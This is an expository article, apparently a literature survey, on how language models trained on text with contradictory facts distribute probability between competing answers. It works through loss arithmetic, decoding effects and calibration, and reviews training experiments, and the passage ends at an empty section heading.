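# Do language models represent disagreement in their training text as uncertainty, or settle on the majority answer?

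## What disagreement in the training text is, and what next-token training should do with it

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network's internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts a very large body of writing well. This writing is called the training text or corpus. Much of it comes from the web, where pages contradict each other. Two articles may give different dates for the same battle, or different populations for the same town. *Corpus disagreement* means that the training text contains incompatible answers to the same factual question. Researchers want to know how this disagreement affects the finished model. The model's probabilities could stay spread over the competing answers, and its stated confidence could drop accordingly, or it could give the most common answer with full confidence.

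Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. These are its *output probabilities*. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, so a next-token predictor also has a probability for any complete answer. Kalai and Vempala stress this equivalence in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). To write text, a program uses the output probabilities to pick each token. *Sampling* draws the token at random in proportion to its probability, while *greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one.

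Entropy measures how spread out the probability is across the possible answers. It is the sum of −p ln p over all the answers, in units called nats. If one answer has all the probability, the entropy is 0. If two answers each have probability 1/2, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

A *base model* is trained only to predict text. A *post-trained model* is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards to turn it into a chat assistant. The arithmetic below applies to base models, because post-training optimizes for other objectives and can change the spread.

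### Error, change, dispute, and questions that are merely ambiguous

Documents give different answers for several reasons. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) classifies those reasons for models that answer from retrieved web pages, and its distinctions also apply to training text.

Some conflicts come from error. One page gives 4 April 2017 as the release date of season 5 of the television series *Prison Break*, while another gives 30 May 2017, the date of the season's last episode. Other conflicts come from change over time. Pages written at different times put the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38, and each figure may have been right when it was written. Still other conflicts are disputes in which informed sources take opposite sides and there is no settled answer, such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes.

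An ambiguous question can produce the same variety of answers without any disagreement. "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" has different correct answers for different cities, and in police jargon "CI" stands for both Confidential Informant and Circle Inspector. Cattan and colleagues told their annotators to treat answers as complementary if one person could plausibly accept all of them at once. A difference in detail, such as "April 1912" beside "10 April 1912", does not count as a conflict either. The test matters when measuring models, because a model that divides its probability between the two meanings of "CI" is representing ambiguity in the question rather than disagreement in its sources.

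Annotators applied the scheme to 458 search queries and the pages that Google returned for them. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary answers in 115, conflicting opinions or research results in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5. The researchers had picked queries likely to cause conflict, and search engines rank unreliable pages lower, so these are not natural rates. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses the dataset, lists having only five misinformation cases as a limitation, and adds a version with planted falsehoods to compensate.

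Wikipedia, a standard ingredient of training corpora, provides better evidence of how often training text contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 short factual statements at random from the English edition of November 2024 and used a search-and-reasoning system to look for contradicting passages elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The system flagged 44 statements, and human checkers confirmed 23. The resulting rate of 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%) is a lower bound, because the system can miss contradictions. In a larger hand-checked set, more than half of the contradictions were numerical, and 42% of the numerical ones were off by exactly one, often in a year. The same method found contradictions for 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a question set whose designers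 meant each question to have a single answer. The rate is probably higher on the open web, which lacks Wikipedia's active editors to reconcile its pages, though Semnani and colleagues did not measure it.

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the term *intra-memory conflict* for incompatible versions of a fact in one model's parameters, as distinct from a conflict between what the model has stored and what its prompt contains. They divide facts into static, temporal and disputable ones, and expect the output probabilities to reflect several competing answers for the last two. However, they note that a model will also produce a flat distribution if it has learned almost nothing about a fact.

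### A birthplace that splits 70 to 30

Suppose that a hundred documents in a corpus name the birthplace of Orla Venning, a fictional botanist. Seventy give town A and thirty give town B. A is then the *majority answer* and B the *minority answer*, and neither word implies anything about which town is right. A base model receives the prompt "Orla Venning was born in", and for simplicity only the two towns are possible continuations. (In practice an answer has many wordings, and its probability is the sum over all of them.)

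- *Frequency matching*: the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text, so 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.
- *Sharpening*: the model gives A more than its share, while B keeps some probability, for instance 0.85 and 0.15.
- *Majority collapse*: the model gives A nearly all the probability, for instance 0.99, although the text is divided.

Sharpening gradually becomes collapse, with 95/5 somewhere near the border, but the practical difference between them is large. At 99/1, a model's output probabilities for Venning's birthplace are almost the same as those for a person whose birthplace all hundred documents agree on.

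A statistical text predictor does not have to settle on the majority answer. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) describes a "classic view" that a model is more likely to generate the most frequent statement, whether or not it is true. This is correct about the likeliest output, but it doesn't specify how much probability the less frequent statement keeps. The training objective determines that.

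### Where the training loss is lowest

During pretraining the network incurs a penalty at every token: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average of this penalty, which goes by the names log loss and cross-entropy. If the model gives A the probability q, each of the seventy A documents costs −ln q and each of the thirty B documents costs −ln(1 − q). The average is

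L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

Its derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, and the loss rises on either side of that point. The average loss is 0.611 nats at 70/30, 0.935 at 95/5, 1.389 at 99/1, and infinite at 100/0, where each B document has a loss of −ln 0. Moving from 70/30 toward 100/0 raises the average because the loss falls only a little on the seventy A documents and rises far more on the thirty B documents.

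The minimum of 0.611 nats is also the entropy of a 70/30 split, and no predictor can get below it without some way to tell from the preceding words which town a given document will name. A model that predicts 85/15 has a loss only 0.07 nats above the minimum, compared with 0.32 for 95/5 and 0.78 for 99/1. Collapse onto the majority answer therefore raises the loss substantially, but moderate sharpening raises it so little that training may leave some of it in place.

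The result does not depend on the numbers in the example. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) states this condition as S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), with equality only when p = q, where S(p, q) is the expected score of forecast p when the data follow q. The logarithmic score satisfies it. The paper also shows that the property extends from single tokens to whole strings, because if every conditional token probability matches the data, their product matches the data's probability for the complete sentence. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) also concludes that such a rule gives a model no incentive to predict a distorted distribution.

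Scoring the model on accuracy would reward it for always giving the majority answer. Suppose training gave one point whenever the model's sampled town matched the town in the document, and nothing otherwise. A model that matched the 70/30 split in the documents would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that always answered A would score 0.70. The intuition that models "learn the most common answer" fits this score, but pretraining uses log loss, which penalises always answering A.

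The calculus locates the minimum of the loss but doesn't establish whether training reaches it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should at least come close. If the loss falls when we multiply the weight of a group of a trained model's outputs by some factor s other than 1 and renormalise, the model was not at a minimum. For the Venning case, with A as the group, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is q − 0.7, the amount by which the model's probability for A exceeds A's share in the corpus. A model at 95/5 has a slope of 0.25, so it can lower its loss by reducing the weight on A. The argument requires the network to be flexible enough to make this adjustment. A large network can easily rescale a broad group of outputs, but adjusting the odds for one obscure botanist without changing anyone else's birthplace requires more flexibility.

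### What a uniform answer does and does not prove

Users of a chat assistant see the text that decoding produces, not the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so a model that gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30% will answer A every time, as will a model that splits them 51/49. Even a thousand identical greedy answers are therefore consistent with a model whose probabilities exactly match how often each answer appears in the training text.

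Sampling can also hide the split. Most systems have a *temperature* setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalises. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.49 and 0.09, which renormalise to about 84/16. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The table shows how this affects someone who asks the same question ten times.

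| Model's probabilities, A/B | Entropy (nats) | Greedy answer | After temperature 0.5 | Chance of ten A's in ten samples, T = 1 | The same, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.611 | A | 84/16 | 3% | 19% |
| 85/15 | 0.423 | A | 97/3 | 20% | 74% |
| 95/5 | 0.199 | A | 99.7/0.3 | 60% | 97% |
| 99/1 | 0.056 | A | 99.99/0.01 | 90% | 99.9% |

If a frequency-matching model with a 70/30 split is asked ten times at temperature 0.5, it will answer A every time in nearly one run in five. With an 85/15 split, it will do so in three runs in four. *Nucleus sampling*, another common method, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 leaves a 70/30 split unchanged but removes B entirely from a 95/5 split. To establish collapse, an experimenter has to read the probabilities directly or draw many samples at temperature 1 with no truncation.

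### Sources, and the wording of the prompt

So far the prompt has carried no information about the kind of document it belongs to. Real prompts do carry such information, and a good predictor uses it. Let the corpus be ten times as large, with a thousand documents on Venning: 750 encyclopedia articles, 90% of which give A, and 250 forum posts, 10% of which give A. The A documents number 675 + 25 = 700, so the overall split is still 70/30. The model's best prediction is now a mixture over sources:

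P(answer | prompt) = sum over sources of P(source | prompt) × P(answer | source).

If the prompt fits both kinds of document equally well, the model can use only their overall proportions, and the formula gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose instead that the prompt has the stiff opening of a biographical entry, which is six times as likely in an encyclopedia as on a forum. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is encyclopedic rises from 0.75 to about 0.95, and the probability of A rises to 0.86. A slangy opening that is twelve times as likely on a forum lowers the encyclopedic probability to 0.20 and the probability of A to 0.26, so greedy decoding would produce B. The three cases differ only in the prompt's phrasing, with the same corpus and parameters.

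Describing "the model's answer" to a question therefore requires giving the prompt too. The mixture also affects what counts as frequency matching. Seventy documents out of a hundred may be the right benchmark for one prompt and the wrong one for another, because the relevant text is the text that resembles the prompt.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the mixture its general form. In this theory, each document has a hidden "concept" that shapes its wording, and a model's prediction averages over the concepts that fit the prompt. The theory describes an ideal model, one that reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise treats concepts as latent, learned in pretraining and evoked by different prompts.

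Joshi and colleagues came closer to the encyclopedia-and-forum case. They trained a small transformer, the standard type of network for language models, on arithmetic equations from several artificial authors. Each operator had one true and one false meaning. Reliable authors used the true meaning with a probability between 80% and 100%, unreliable ones with a probability between 0% and 20%, and every line opened with a token naming its author. The researchers then tested the model on equations that paired an author with an operator that author had never used in training. The model gave the true result a higher probability when the author had been more reliable on the other operators, but only if the training data contained a recognisable group of reliable authors. The experiment supports the idea that a network can learn a different answer for each kind of source. The author token makes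 it a weaker model of web text, because forum posts seldom come with a label showing how reliable they are, and the network has to infer the source from style.

Full-scale pretraining experiments suggest that knowing the source of a text helps a model predict it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text, which lets the model learn P(answer | source) directly. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses with other labels, including quality and topic. Only the addresses consistently lowered the loss from early in training, and a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched the benchmark results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality and topic labels had no noticeable effect. Neither result concerns disputed facts in particular.

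But a network doesn't have to average. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes an alternative in which the model selects the single most likely hypothesis about the prompt and predicts from that alone. The most likely source of the neutral Venning prompt is an encyclopedia, so a model that selects would answer 90/10, while a model that averages would answer 70/30. An observer who knew only the overall count would call the 90/10 answer sharpening, although it exactly matches the split among encyclopedias.

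### Two kinds of calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. For a language model trained on text that contains disagreement, calibration can mean two things. *Calibration to the corpus* means that the model's probability for each answer matches how often that answer is asserted in the training text. *Calibration to the truth* means that a fraction p of the answers the model gives with confidence p are correct.

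If the training text splits 70/30 on the birthplace of each of a hundred people like Venning, a model that matches those frequencies is calibrated to the text on all of them. Whether it is also calibrated to the truth depends on how often the majority answer is right. If the majority is right for 70 of the hundred, it is. If the majority is right for 95, the frequency-matching model is underconfident, and a model that sharpened the split to 95/5 would be calibrated to the truth. If many documents copied the same mistake and the majority is right for only 40, the frequency-matching model is overconfident and a sharpened one is worse. Log loss on the corpus can't distinguish these cases, because the documents are identical in all of them. Sharpening therefore departs from the text, and may make the model either better or worse calibrated to the truth.

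Calibration to the corpus is also a weaker condition than frequency matching. Suppose the documents split 90/10 on one person's birthplace and 50/50 on another's. A model that gives 70/30 for both is calibrated on average, because the answers it gives probability 0.7 have an average share of 70% in the documents, but it matches neither split. Good calibration over thousands of questions therefore doesn't show that the model tracks the division on any single question.

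Kalai and Vempala's theorem makes the gap between corpus and truth precise, in a setting without disagreement. They consider *factoids*, arbitrary plausible statements that are each true or false and that no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch on a given Tuesday. Write p for the distribution of factoids in the language that the training documents come from, and g for the distribution of factoids that the model generates without a prompt. The model is calibrated to the source distribution p if, among the factoids it generates with probability z, the average probability under p is also z. The quantity Mis(g, p) measures how far g is from being calibrated, after sorting the factoids into bins by their probability under g.

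The theorem assumes n training documents, drawn independently, each with at most one factoid and none with a false one. True factoids must be rare among the plausible ones, at most e^(−s) times as numerous as the false ones. And the world must be regular: given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. Then for any training algorithm and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

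hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false factoid, and MF is the number of factoids that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. If there are a million documents and a million falsehoods for every truth, a fifth of the documents contain a fact that occurs once, and δ = 0.01, then a perfectly calibrated model must generate falsehoods at least 19% of the time, even though its training text contains none. When many facts appear only once, this indicates that many others don't appear at all. A calibrated model assigns probability to these unseen facts, but since it can't distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

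The bound depends heavily on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without equal expected probabilities, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models with prompts and to the answer "I don't know". Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple word-pair models trained on film facts. The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%. Their paper also shows how easily the two senses of calibration are confused, since its prose explains calibration as the proportion of statements that are factual, while its formula compares the model with the data distribution.

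The theorem does not cover Venning's birthplace, because the birthplace appears a hundred times and the corpus contains falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate facts that recur in training, and their theorem assumes a corpus without falsehoods. When the text is divided, the link between calibration and falsehood is more direct. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model identical to its error-free training distribution would make no errors. A model identical to a 70/30 distribution, sampled at temperature 1, gives the wrong town 30% of the time if A is right and 70% of the time if B is right. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training data under "garbage in, garbage out" but do not treat them formally, because they consider the effect self-evident.

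### Why a trained model may miss the optimum

A model does best on the training objective when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, and experimenters can use this matching as a baseline. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses corpora that contain each problem twice, once with a correct answer and once with an error. A model that matches frequencies would therefore give the correct answer exactly half the probability, but some of the trained models depart from that figure. There are several reasons to expect departures.

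A model can spread probability across several answers because it has too little capacity, even when its training text agrees. Krestnikov also trained models on a corpus without any false rule and measured how they divided probability between the correct completion and a fixed list of false ones. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct completion 99.7% of the total. A model with 3.5 million gave it 64.1%, and the rest went to strings that occur nowhere in the corpus. The smaller model was too small to learn the text, but an observer might mistake its spread for disagreement in the corpus. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a large model has far more capacity but also far more facts to learn.

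A small number of mentions has a similar effect. A hundred mentions of Venning are a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens. Moving the prediction from 95/5 to 70/30 lowers the loss by 0.32 nats per mention, or about 32 nats in total, and the same parameters are used for countless other predictions where the loss can fall further. With only three mentions, the network may never store the birthplace and may guess it from the surname or from the towns where botanists usually come from. Its output then reflects general patterns and almost nothing in the documents about Venning.

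Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, which changes the counts. If fifty of the seventy A documents are copies of one article, removing the duplicates leaves 21 documents for A and 30 for B, so A is no longer the majority answer in the corpus, though it is on the web. Repeating examples during training raises their count instead. Miao and Kearns deliberately repeated as little as 5% of their training examples, which made the models less calibrated and cut hallucination by up to 40%. Some training recipes also change the target. Label smoothing, which Shao and colleagues discuss, takes a fixed fraction of the probability from the observed answers and spreads it over the whole vocabulary. At a fraction of 10%, the optimum for Venning becomes roughly 63% for A and 27% for B, with the rest on tokens that no document uses.

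The order of the documents may also matter. The derivation weighs all hundred at once, whereas training processes them in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch. If the thirty B documents came last, the final adjustments would all favour B. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the late adjustments and on how many other documents come in between, and the loss calculation doesn't estimate it. The web-domain method offers an indirect hint that the end of training matters. Models that had seen every document with its domain in front performed worse without the domain, so the method uses plain documents for the last tenth of training. That result concerns the format of the text, and it is unclear whether the end of training affects facts as strongly.

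## Training experiments that fix how often each answer appears

A researcher who writes the training text knows how often each answer appears in it, and can compare those frequencies with the trained model's probabilities. In an ideal experiment, the researcher would invent thousands of facts, write two versions of each, and set how often each version appears, at a ratio of 50/50, 70/30 or 95/5 depending on the fact. The researcher would then train a model from scratch on this text and measure the probability it gives each version. Several experiments do part of this.

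### Mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions

The most extensive set of training runs is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint by Krestnikov. It first appeared in March 2026 as *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. The current version covers more than 500 runs and withdraws some of the original claims because later control experiments did not support them.

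Krestnikov's program generates problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with a step-by-step solution in English. The main models follow the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and have 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Later runs use the newer Qwen3 design and go up to 3.08 billion parameters. Every model trains from scratch on the generated text alone.

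The wrong solutions contain either random or coherent errors. A *random* error is a plausible slip at one step, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, so one problem can have many different wrong answers. A *coherent* error applies the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of a type, so each problem has exactly one wrong answer.

The experiments also use two kinds of corpus. In the standard corpus, each problem appears once, with either a right or a wrong solution, so the ratio of right to wrong solutions holds for the corpus as a whole. In the "denoising" corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with its correct solution and one or more times with a wrong one. The denoising corpus is the better model of corpus disagreement because it includes conflicting solutions to every problem, at a known ratio.

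### Why pair accuracy misleads

The March version evaluated models mainly by *pair accuracy*, the fraction of problems on which a model scores the correct solution higher than one wrong solution. This works well enough when there is only one wrong answer, but it can mislead when there are several. Suppose half the text is correct and the other half is split equally among ten different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct string a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so its pair accuracy is 100% even though it has only reproduced the frequencies in the text. A model that gave the correct string 0.2 and each error 0.08 would also score 100%, with 80% of its probability on wrong answers.

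The current version therefore relies on the *aggregate share*, which compares the correct answer c with all the false answers f₁, …, f_N together:

aggregate share = P(c) / (P(c) + P(f₁) + … + P(f_N)).

When half the text is correct, a frequency-matching model has an aggregate share of 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. To compute this share, Krestnikov wrote a program that lists every false answer the error generator could have produced for a problem.

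On the denoising corpus, with one random error for every correct solution, the 86M model had a pair accuracy of 87.4% but an aggregate share of only 59.0%, compared with 50% for an even split. The aggregate share on the standard corpus was almost the same, at 59.4%. So the model gives correct solutions more probability than their frequency warrants, but only modestly.

An experiment with several false rules shows how far the measures can diverge. For each type of problem, Krestnikov created a pool of N false rules and picked one at random for each wrong solution. Correct solutions always made up half of the total.

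| False rules per problem type | Pair accuracy, 3.5M model | Aggregate share, 3.5M model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The March version cited the rising pair accuracy as evidence that models favour the truth more strongly as falsehoods become more varied and harder to compress. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. The aggregate share doesn't rise. Pair accuracy rises because each added rule splits the false half of the probability into smaller pieces, and the correct answer more easily exceeds each one.

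Ranking the right answer above a wrong one also doesn't mean a model can produce it. In the March version's tests, the 86M models preferred the correct solution in 99.2% of arithmetic pairs. When models of that size had to write solutions themselves, they got none of the multi-step arithmetic problems right.

### Changing the ratio

The clearest evidence that frequency affects which answer a model prefers comes from the 3.5M model trained on the standard corpus. As the coherent false rule's share of the solutions rose from 50% to 60, 70 and 80%, the model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 52.8, 72.2, 85.3 and 90.4% of pairs, respectively. Each problem has only one false answer, so splitting cannot inflate these percentages. Being mathematically wrong did not visibly reduce how often the false rule's answer ranked higher.

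However, a model can rank the false answer first in 90% of pairs without giving it 90% of the probability. It would do so if it gave the false answer 55% on nine problems out of ten and 45% on the tenth, or 99% on nine and 1% on the tenth. A model that matched the 80/20 split exactly on every problem would rank the false answer first every time. The rankings alone are therefore compatible with frequency matching plus some noise, with sharpening, and with near-collapse.

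The March version also gives the average difference in loss per token between the two solutions. At 60, 70 and 80% false text, the false solution's loss was lower by 0.009, 0.019 and 0.033 nats per token. If the model matched frequencies, the difference over a whole solution would be the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39 nats. The measured differences grow in the proportion 1 : 2.1 : 3.7, close to the predicted 1 : 2.1 : 3.4. This is weak evidence for frequency matching, because the comparison tests only the shape of the curve, and the actual probabilities also depend on how many tokens the solutions contain.

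Probability has been measured directly for training on equal amounts of correct and coherently wrong text. On the standard corpus, the aggregate share was 47.3% for the 3.5M model, 49.2% at 12M, 50.0% at 26M and 50.1% at 86M. These averages are almost exactly the 50% that frequency matching predicts, but a model that put all its probability on the right answer for half the problems and on the wrong answer for the other half would also average 50%.

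Krestnikov varied the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions for individual problems on the denoising corpus, using the 86M model. Each problem appeared once with its correct solution and one, two or four times with random errors.

| Errors per correct solution | Correct share of the text | Aggregate share | Aggregate share, answers of equal length | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
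| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

(The first row is lower than the 59.0% from the main experiment because this test includes some problems that the stricter one leaves out.)

The model gives a problem's correct answer less probability as that answer becomes rarer in the training text, but still well above its share of the text. With four errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give odds of 1 to 4 on the correct answer. The model gives odds of about 1 to 1.8, or 1 to 2.2 when the answers have equal length. Pair accuracy at this ratio is still 76.3%, even though nearly two thirds of the probability is on false answers.

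This excess does not fit the usual idea of sharpening, in which a model exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. In the last row, the correct solution to a given problem appears once and so does each error, so the correct solution has no lead to exaggerate. But the correct method recurs across thousands of other problems, and the model can apply it to the given one. Each ratio had only two training runs, so the exact sizes of the excess are uncertain.

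### The leak at small sizes

When a model's share of correct answers is higher than in its training data, the result is easier to interpret than when it is lower. A model can reproduce a 50/50 split between right and wrong solutions only if it can work out the right one. A model that has not learned the mathematics spreads probability over various wrong answers, which lowers its share of correct answers even if it has no preference for wrong ones.

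The models trained on error-free text show the size of this leak. Their correct share was 64.1% at 3.5M, 93.2% at 12M, 97.3% at 26M and 99.7% at 86M. On the denoising corpus, with one random error per correct solution, the same four sizes had shares of 18.6, 31.6, 44.1 and 59.0%. Much of this rise is probably just growing competence, so it doesn't show that small models prefer errors or that larger ones come to prefer the truth. The leak on clean text may understate the problem, since it is under 3 points at 26M, while the share on mixed text is about 6 points below the 50% that would match the corpus.

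Another series tested models on problems absent from training. With random errors, and counting only answers of equal length, the correct share was 15.1% at 3.5M parameters, 45.5% at 86M and 48.5% at 202M. The 86M model's preference for correct solutions therefore did not appear on this test, where models of that size leaked 9 points even after training on clean text. Two Qwen3-design models, with 418M and 474M parameters, reached 56.8% and 54.9%. A GPT-2 design of nearly the same size averaged 51.2%, with one run above the matching range and one inside it. With coherent errors, every model from 3.5M to 474M stayed within about 2.5 points of 50%. The paper's most stable finding is thus that models divide probability between two equally learnable answers. Their preference for correct answers over random errors is small and depends on model size and design.

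### When the model can predict the error

Unlike coherent errors, random errors take many forms and can't be predicted from the problem. Krestnikov tried to separate these two properties with a *learnable selector*. In this corpus, a wrong answer to a × b is the true product plus a number from a fixed table of ten, and one digit of the problem determines which number is added. The errors still take many forms, but a model can learn to predict them from the problem.

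With the selector, the correct answer's share fell below 50%, whereas it had been above 50% with random errors in the Qwen3 models. In harder versions of the task, the choice of table entry depended on two or three digits. The models learned those selectors less well, and the correct answer's share rose back to about 50%. One possible explanation is that a model gives false answers more probability when it can predict which false answer will appear.

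The results do not establish that reading. The random-error and selector corpora used different problems, so the models may have learned the arithmetic better from one than from the other. A share below 50% may also reflect lower confidence in the correct answer, without any more probability going to the specific error that the selector picks. Between the correct answer and the selected error alone, the 418M model still put 66.3% of the probability on the correct answer. That share fell below half only when all the other possible errors were included, so the model put some probability on wrong answers that the training rule would never produce for that problem. A model that had learned both rules perfectly and matched their frequencies would put 50% on the correct answer and 50% on the selected error. Krestnikov presents compression as one interpretation of these results, and no longer as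 something the experiments measure.

### From algebra to facts

Mathematics is a poor stand-in for disputed facts in one important respect. A model can use a general method to solve problems it has never seen, but no such method would give the birthplace of Orla Venning, the fictional botanist. Correct solutions receive more probability than random errors because of that method. Coherent errors are a better comparison because they are about as easy to learn as correct solutions, and the model's probabilities then roughly follow how often each answer appears in training.

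Krestnikov tried to repeat the tests on Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing the names of people, places and organisations. With random replacements, the correct name's share of the total probability was uninformative, because each problem had on average 2,764 possible false names and their combined probability far exceeded that of the correct one. Even models trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct name only 1.7 to 5.6% of the total, when a perfect score would be about 100%. With a single false version per prompt, the correct share averaged 52.4%, close to matching. But that figure comes from only 25 problems with answers of equal length, and models trained on clean text reached no more than about 72% on them.

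*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on facts. The researchers built a network of facts with the structure of the Wikidata database and gave its entities fictional names, so that the facts could not have been in GPT-2's earlier training data. They then simulated a group of experts, each of which had the correct version of any given fact with probability c and otherwise had a corrupted version with a different entity of the same type, such as another country or person. They generated ten million paragraphs of simple sentences from the experts' versions of the facts and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them.

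When sampling at temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to c, the fraction of facts that an individual expert knew, as expected under frequency matching. A model that had collapsed onto the most common answer would have been equally accurate at any temperature. With greedy decoding, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when there were 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts. The experts made different mistakes, so the true answer was usually the most common one even though most statements were false.

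*Transcendence* (2024) considers a source that picks a random output with probability ρ and is otherwise correct. The paper proves that some temperature below 1 makes a model trained on such a source more accurate than the source. If ρ is 0.8 and one of a thousand possible answers is correct, the correct answer has a probability of 0.2008 and each wrong one 0.0008. A temperature of 0.5 raises the correct answer's probability to about 98%. But if the errors are all the same wrong answer, making up 80% of the text, the same temperature cuts the correct answer's probability from 20% to about 6%.

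Abreu and colleagues' result is direct evidence that a model trained on contradictory statements about invented facts can spread probability across the versions, and that decoding can then hide the spread completely. The evidence is limited because the model is small, old and fine-tuned, and because the accuracy is an average over many facts, which doesn't show that the model matches the split on each one. The experiment also doesn't test a 70/30 division between two answers with substantial support, because it set the true answer against many scattered errors.

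### Mixing conflicting text into larger models

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained larger models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on varied proportions of conflicting text. They took facts from Wikidata, created conflicting versions by swapping in a different entity, and had a language model write supporting passages for each version. They then continued pretraining Qwen1.5-4B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on this text. Each run used 1.06 billion tokens, with original and conflicting text in a ratio of 1:0, 2:1, 1:1 or 2:3.

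Even with two documents supporting the original answer for each conflicting one, the rate at which models gave that answer fell by 41.5% in one model and by 37.6% in Mistral-7B. (The first model is LLaMA2-7B in the results but LLaMA3-8B in the description of the experiment.) The rate fell further as conflicting text increased. This seems to contradict both frequency matching and majority collapse, because under either one, an answer supported by two thirds of the documents about a fact should remain the most probable.

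The likely explanation is that Su and colleagues set the ratio for the training mix as a whole and not for each fact. A fact may then appear mostly or only in its conflicting version, and a model that learned that version would switch answers without comparing the two. The scoring also leaves out the probability of each answer, which is needed to measure uncertainty. The researchers recorded only which of four multiple-choice options had the highest probability, so a change from 51/49 to 49/51 counts as much as a change from 99/1 to 1/99.

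Many of the conflicts are also not strictly disagreements. The researchers used misinformation, changes over time, and words or names with more than one meaning. In the original text of their example, the American actress Anne Hathaway receives a Primetime Emmy Award. The change over time is a Hugo Award in April 2033, and the ambiguous version is a Hugo Award for a writer with the same name. Even the misinformation, a Hugo Award for the actress, is compatible with the original, since one person can win both. The experiment shows that conflicting text can displace answers a model already had, but it does not measure how a model divides its probability when the text about a fact is split between answers.

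Two papers on *knowledge overshadowing* study a neighbouring effect, in which a common fact displaces a rarer fact with similar wording. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning five models, from Pythia-410m to Llama-2-7b, on sets of statements with varying imbalance. False answers became more frequent as the imbalance grew, and larger models gave more of them. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) fits the rate of false answers R to the relative popularity P of the common fact with the formula

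R(P) = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants. Each doubling of the common fact's popularity therefore adds the same amount to the error rate.

The two facts in these experiments don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions, and the training text includes the rare one too. A model that matched frequencies for the full wording of each question would not make these errors. The results therefore complicate counting documents, because text about one question can shift the answer to another. For example, if another botanist called Venning were far more famous, her birthplace might take probability from both versions of Orla's.

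### Repeated examples

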